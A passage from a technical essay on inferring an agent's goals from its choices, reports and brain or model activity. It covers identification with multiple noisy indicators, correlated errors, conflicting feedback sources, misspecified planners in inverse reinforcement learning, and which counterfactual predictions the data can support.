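People still have a reason to trust the assumptions when they apply them to other people, because each observer knows something about their own wants and mistakes, and other people have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl might be the only one of his kind.

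This support is much weaker for an agent unlike people. Suppose a programmer wants a chess program that loses to children and rewards it for losing, but mistypes a sign in the search procedure, so the program looks for the moves with the lowest reward. The program therefore plays to win. It would be a bizarre coincidence for a person to combine a goal of losing with a habit of choosing the worst moves for that goal, but here one wrong character is enough, so odds of 99 to 1 against a sign flip may be too confident. If the programmer corrects the search, the program will start to lose, which will surprise anyone who had assumed, as they would of a person, that its goal was to win.

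## Combining the sources and testing the answer

An observer may have several sources of information about the same agents, such as their choices, their answers and readings of their brain activity, without knowing how reliable each source is. If the sources' errors are unrelated, the observer can work out each source's reliability and how common each goal is without learning any agent's true goal.

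### Three imperfect indicators

Suppose 10,000 walkers come to the fork, where the left branch leads to the sea and the right branch to the hills. Each walker wants to reach one or the other. The observer records which branch each walker takes, which destination the walker claims to want, and which one a brain scan suggests the walker wants. Any of the three may indicate the wrong goal.

| Took | Claimed to want | Scan suggested | Walkers | Of these, want the sea (hidden from the observer) |
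|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | 4,548 | 4,536 |
| Left | Left | Right | 612 | 504 |
| Left | Right | Left | 532 | 504 |
| Left | Right | Right | 308 | 56 |
| Right | Left | Left | 1,992 | 1,944 |
| Right | Left | Right | 648 | 216 |
| Right | Right | Left | 328 | 216 |
| Right | Right | Right | 1,032 | 24 |

The seven unknowns are the share of walkers who want the sea and, for each of the three indicators, the chance that it points left for a walker who wants the sea and the chance that it does for one who wants the hills. The eight counts supply seven independent frequencies, because they must add up to 10,000. With only the first two indicators, there would be five unknowns and three independent frequencies, and the same data would fit whether 80% or 50% of the walkers wanted the sea.

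With all three indicators, the observer can solve for everything:

1. Compare how often two indicators both point left with how often unrelated ones would. Since 60% of walkers took the left branch and 78% claimed to want it, unrelated indicators would both point left for 46.8% of walkers. They do so for 51.6%, an excess of 0.048. The excess is 0.064 for branch and scan, and 0.0768 for claim and scan.
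2. Each excess equals s(1 − s) × g × g′. Here s is the share who want the sea, and g and g′ are the two indicators' gaps, meaning how much more often each points left for walkers who want the sea. Multiplying the two excesses that involve the branch and dividing by the third gives s(1 − s) × g² = 0.04 for the branch. The same calculation gives 0.0576 for the claim and 0.1024 for the scan.
3. Count each left as 1 and each right as 0, and subtract each indicator's average. Multiply the three results for each walker, then average over all walkers. This gives −0.023, which equals s(1 − s)(1 − 2s) times the product of the three gaps. Together with step 2, it implies that s is 0.8 or 0.2.
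4. If s is 0.8, the gaps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The indicators' averages then show that walkers who want the sea take the left branch 70% of the time, and those who want the hills take it 20% of the time.

The last two numbers describe the walkers' competence, since 30% of the first group and 20% of the second take the wrong branch. The observer can also estimate what individual walkers want. Of the walkers who went right, claimed to want the left branch and had a scan that suggested right, a third want the sea.

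The other solution, s = 0.2, swaps the two groups. Only 20% of walkers then want the sea, and every indicator is wrong more often than right for both groups. This is the sign flip again, and it fits the counts perfectly. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that at least one indicator is better than chance, meaning that it points left more often for walkers who want the sea than for those who don't.

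Joseph Kruskal proved the theorem behind this method in 1977, and *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extended it to many other models. For two goals and three yes-or-no indicators, the solution is unique, apart from swapping the two goals' labels, if every indicator carries some information about the goal and some walkers have each goal. If all the walkers wanted the sea, the indicators would be uncorrelated, and the method relies on their correlations. It therefore needs many agents with different goals, or one agent whose goal changes from trip to trip.

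Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues mention a model with three hidden groups and four yes-or-no indicators. It has 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies, yet infinitely many solutions fit. They show that five such indicators are enough for a unique solution with three or four groups, except at special values of the unknowns that have probability zero. The observer must also know how many groups there are.

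### Errors with a common cause

The method assumes that, among walkers with the same goal, the three indicators' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that all 10,000 walkers want the sea, but 2,000 passed a signpost turned the wrong way. These walkers tend to take the right branch, say they want it and have scans that suggest they want it. If they do so as often as the hill walkers did, the eight counts will be the same as before. The observer will conclude that 2,000 people wanted the hills, although they wanted the sea and had a false belief about the road.

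A fourth yes-or-no indicator would give nine unknowns and 15 frequencies, leaving six frequencies as checks. These checks would expose many kinds of related errors, but not this one if the signpost affected the fourth indicator in the same way. It would help more to ask the walkers where they want to go instead of which branch they want, because the misled walkers would still answer "the sea".

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show that treating related errors as independent can produce misleading confidence intervals. Seven language models each judged, ten times per item, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. A model tended to repeat its own mistakes, so on one half of the benchmark its ten ratings carried only as much information as one or two independent ones. A method that treated the ratings as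 independent produced 95% confidence intervals for the rate at which each model accepted wrong answers. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the interval excluded the rate calculated from human labels.

Adding a single number for the correlation between ratings helped a lot. Zhang and Martinez prove that five ratings per item are then enough in almost all cases. But their ratings were interchangeable, whereas with a choice, an answer and a scan, each of the three pairs can have a different correlation.

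They also prove that knowing the true answer for a random subset of items removes the need to assume that the model is better than chance. Similarly, knowing where some of the walkers wanted to go would rule out the swap.

### Treating all feedback as choices

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed that an observer could treat every kind of feedback as a softmax choice. For each kind, the observer specifies which options the person had and what outcome each option stands for. Showing a robot a route is a choice among possible routes, and switching it off is a choice between letting it carry on and making it stop. The probability of an option is proportional to e^(β × reward of its outcome), and the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the person's choices.

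Different kinds of evidence can be put on one scale, but each kind can have its own sharpness, meaning how strongly it depends on what the agent prefers. Suppose an agent takes the left branch 73% of the time and says it wants the left branch 88% of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 2, so its answers are twice as sharp as its choices. The observer still has two equations and three unknowns, which are the two sharpnesses and the strength of the agent's preference for the left branch. Reversing the signs of all three fits the data equally well, so the observer can't tell which branch the agent prefers. Measuring either sharpness on a task with a known goal would determine the other two unknowns.

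The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent knew it had. Someone who leaves a robot running may like what it is doing, or may not have noticed the off switch.

### Merging estimates that conflict

Multiplying probabilities works badly when one source rests on a false assumption. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may give in to temptation despite wanting to eat healthily.

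Suppose Alice's words imply that toast is worth 3 more to her than cake, with a standard error of 0.5, and her choices imply the reverse with the same standard error. If the observer treats the errors as normally distributed and multiplies the two likelihoods, the estimated difference is 0 with a standard error of 0.35. The observer would be confident that Alice is indifferent, which neither source suggests.

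Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the observer should become less certain when the sources conflict. In another of their examples, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice.

| Flight | Penalty if time matters most (1 per dollar, 9 per hour) | Penalty if money matters most (9 per dollar, 1 per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 |
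| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 |

Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. If the assistant uses only the weights implied by her statement, or only those implied by her past choices, it will never book either of the middle flights. Yet the $2 flight is best if dollars and hours count equally, and the $6 flight is best if an hour counts twice as much as a dollar. The assistant should therefore allow for weights between the two sets and ask Alice before booking.

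The combined estimate should also keep whatever the two estimates agree on. If both imply using soap to wash the dishes, a household robot doesn't need to ask about soap. But this makes the robot less cautious if both estimates are wrong in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that looks for rewards compatible with behaviour between what the two estimates call for. In a simple test environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well. Such a method protects Alice from a robot that is confidently mistaken, but it doesn't show whether the cake was her mistake or the toast was a pretence.

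### What a slightly wrong planner costs

Many methods for inferring rewards assume a particular planner, and no planner model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate studied the consequences in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2023 and in a follow-up paper in 2024. Some errors are harmless. If the observer assumes the wrong positive sharpness for a softmax agent, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale but still rank all policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate prove that even a very small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

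The two-state agent from earlier shows why. Its true discount factor is 0.5, and it gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for anything else. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.51. The following rewards then reproduce its behaviour exactly:

- 146.8 for staying in state 1 and 298.4 for leaving it
- −0.9 for staying in state 2 and −153.5 for leaving it

These rewards contain a very large potential-shaping term, which has no effect on behaviour at a discount factor of 0.51 but does not cancel at 0.5. A helper who plans with these rewards and the correct discount factor will move the agent to state 2 and keep it there, although the agent wants to be in state 1.

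An observer who knows that switching is worth 0 avoids this problem. With the same wrong discount factor, they infer that staying is worth 0.995 in state 1 and 0.005 in state 2. The theorem therefore describes what can happen when nothing limits the potential, and a correct anchor, such as this known value, can prevent a small error in the discount factor from causing a large error in the inferred rewards.

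In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also show that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if, roughly, changing the reward always makes the observed behaviour noticeably less likely.

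When an agent's choices are almost certain, a small error in the observer's model of its competence can cause a large error in the inferred goals. Suppose a softmax agent with a sharpness of 1 reaches a fork where the left branch is worth 6.9 more than the right. It should go left 99.9% of the time. If occasional inattention lowers this to 99%, an observer who doesn't account for the inattention infers a difference of only 4.6. For an agent that goes left about 73% of the time, the same error of 0.9 percentage points would change the inferred difference by only 0.05. An observer should therefore rely more on choices the agent finds hard than on near-certain ones.

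### Tests that the answer could fail

A reward function that predicts familiar behaviour perfectly may still be wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the observed policy, used as a reward function, always fits perfectly. Of the methods Shah and colleagues tested, the one that predicted behaviour best produced almost worthless rewards. A useful test has to include cases where a wrong answer would lead to a different prediction from the right one.

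One such test is to predict behaviour in an environment the observer did not use to infer the reward. An observer who takes the logarithm of the two-state agent's policy as the reward would predict no change in behaviour when the discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0, because that reward already includes the value of the future. The agent's chance of staying in state 1 actually drops from 79.4% to 73.1%, so this reward fails the test.

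Economists have passed tests like this with real people. Rawat and Rust describe two cases in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Such predictions are much stronger evidence for a model than a good fit to the control group alone.

The observer can hold back other data in the same way. They can infer a goal from an agent's choices after one second and after ten, then predict its choices after a minute. If they think they have found a representation of the goal inside the agent, they can predict what will happen when they change it. They should write down each prediction before seeing the result, because with a flexible enough planner they can explain almost any result afterwards.

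A sign flip passes all these tests if the observer applies it consistently. To test whether a method can detect one, researchers could train two groups of artificial agents that behave identically. One group would want to go left, and the other would want to go right but have a fault that reverses its choices. A method that uses only behaviour can only guess which group an agent belongs to. If adding reports or activations raises its accuracy above 50%, they contain information that behaviour does not. The method might still fail on agents that acquired their goals in some other way.

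The observer should also report the whole feasible reward set, not just one reward function from it. If its discount factor fell to 0, the two-state agent would stay in state 1 anywhere between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on which potential-shaped version of its rewards is right. Reporting only 73.1% would hide that this prediction came from an assumption about one action's reward.

### Predictions that don't need the missing part

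The observer can make some predictions without knowing which reward function in the set is right, because they all give the same result. Suppose someone stops the two-state agent from staying in state 2, so that it always has to return to state 1. With its original rewards, it will now stay in state 1 83.1% of the time. The shaped rewards from earlier and the logarithm of its old policy also give 83.1%.

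*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when data can identify a counterfactual, which is a prediction about what would happen under conditions that nobody has observed.

| Change | Can the observer predict the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Removing an action | Yes, if the possible states remain the same |
| Adding an amount fixed in advance to a reward | Yes |
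| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group the rewards of another | Only in special cases |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally not |

Predictions about percentage changes can be wrong because a percentage change depends on the size of the reward itself. Suppose entering a market costs a firm 100, but an economist who wrongly assumed that the firm had no running costs estimates 150. A fixed subsidy of 10 is worth 10 in both cases, but a 10% subsidy is worth 10 to the firm and 15 in the model. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that a model of this kind overestimates how often firms would enter and leave.

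They also study American farmers, who decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, and data on land prices showed that this was wrong. Despite this error, the model gave the right answer about how farmers would respond to a lasting change in what crops earn. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a tax on fertiliser, the original and corrected models could predict responses in opposite directions.

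Van der Laan and colleagues provide the most useful result for a helper. An observer can use only the logarithm of the policy as the reward and still calculate what the agent would do if it chose more sharply, and how much it would gain, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. A helper can therefore reduce an agent's random errors in a familiar environment without knowing whether the agent wants to be in state 1 or to arrive there. The helper still has to assume that the randomness is error and that the original sharpness is positive.

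Van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer who needs the rewards themselves can anchor them with the average reward in each state under some known policy. This is less demanding than knowing the exact reward of one action, and the average can come, for example, from separate data in which someone recorded the rewards.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the data determine only a narrow set of counterfactual predictions exactly, and they study what an observer can still learn about the others.

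### Ruling out some actions in a new setting

Even a range can be useful if it rules out an action that would do serious harm. Bellot and colleagues try to rule out such actions for the AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system's estimate of the first treatment's advantage in the new patients could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

Another drug holds the new patients' blood pressure at a level that 40% of ordinary patients already have. In that 40%, the first treatment always works and the second treatment works half the time, so the system must believe the first has an advantage of 0.5. These patients contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the average. The system hasn't seen the other 60% at the new blood pressure, and nobody knows what it expects for them, so their contribution could be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The total therefore ranges from −0.4 to 0.8.

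If the treatments worked equally well but more than two thirds of ordinary patients had the relevant blood pressure, the whole range would be above zero, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose the first treatment. The range can also narrow if the observer sees the system in other environments where someone has fixed related variables.

Bellot and colleagues calculate how the range changes under weaker assumptions:

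| What the observer assumes | Possible estimates of the first treatment's advantage |
|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about ordinary patients are exactly right | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Those beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure) | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system has its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
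| The system knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 to 1 |

An imperfect agent also makes prediction harder. If the agent detects a difference between treatments only when it is larger than 0.1, the whole range of possible differences has to lie above 0.1 before the observer can rule out the second treatment.

The third row matters most when the goal is uncertain. The observer doesn't need to know the system's exact goal, but does need some link between that goal and the measured outcome. As the assumed agreement falls from 90% to zero, the range widens until it runs from −1 to 1, and the observer learns nothing from it.
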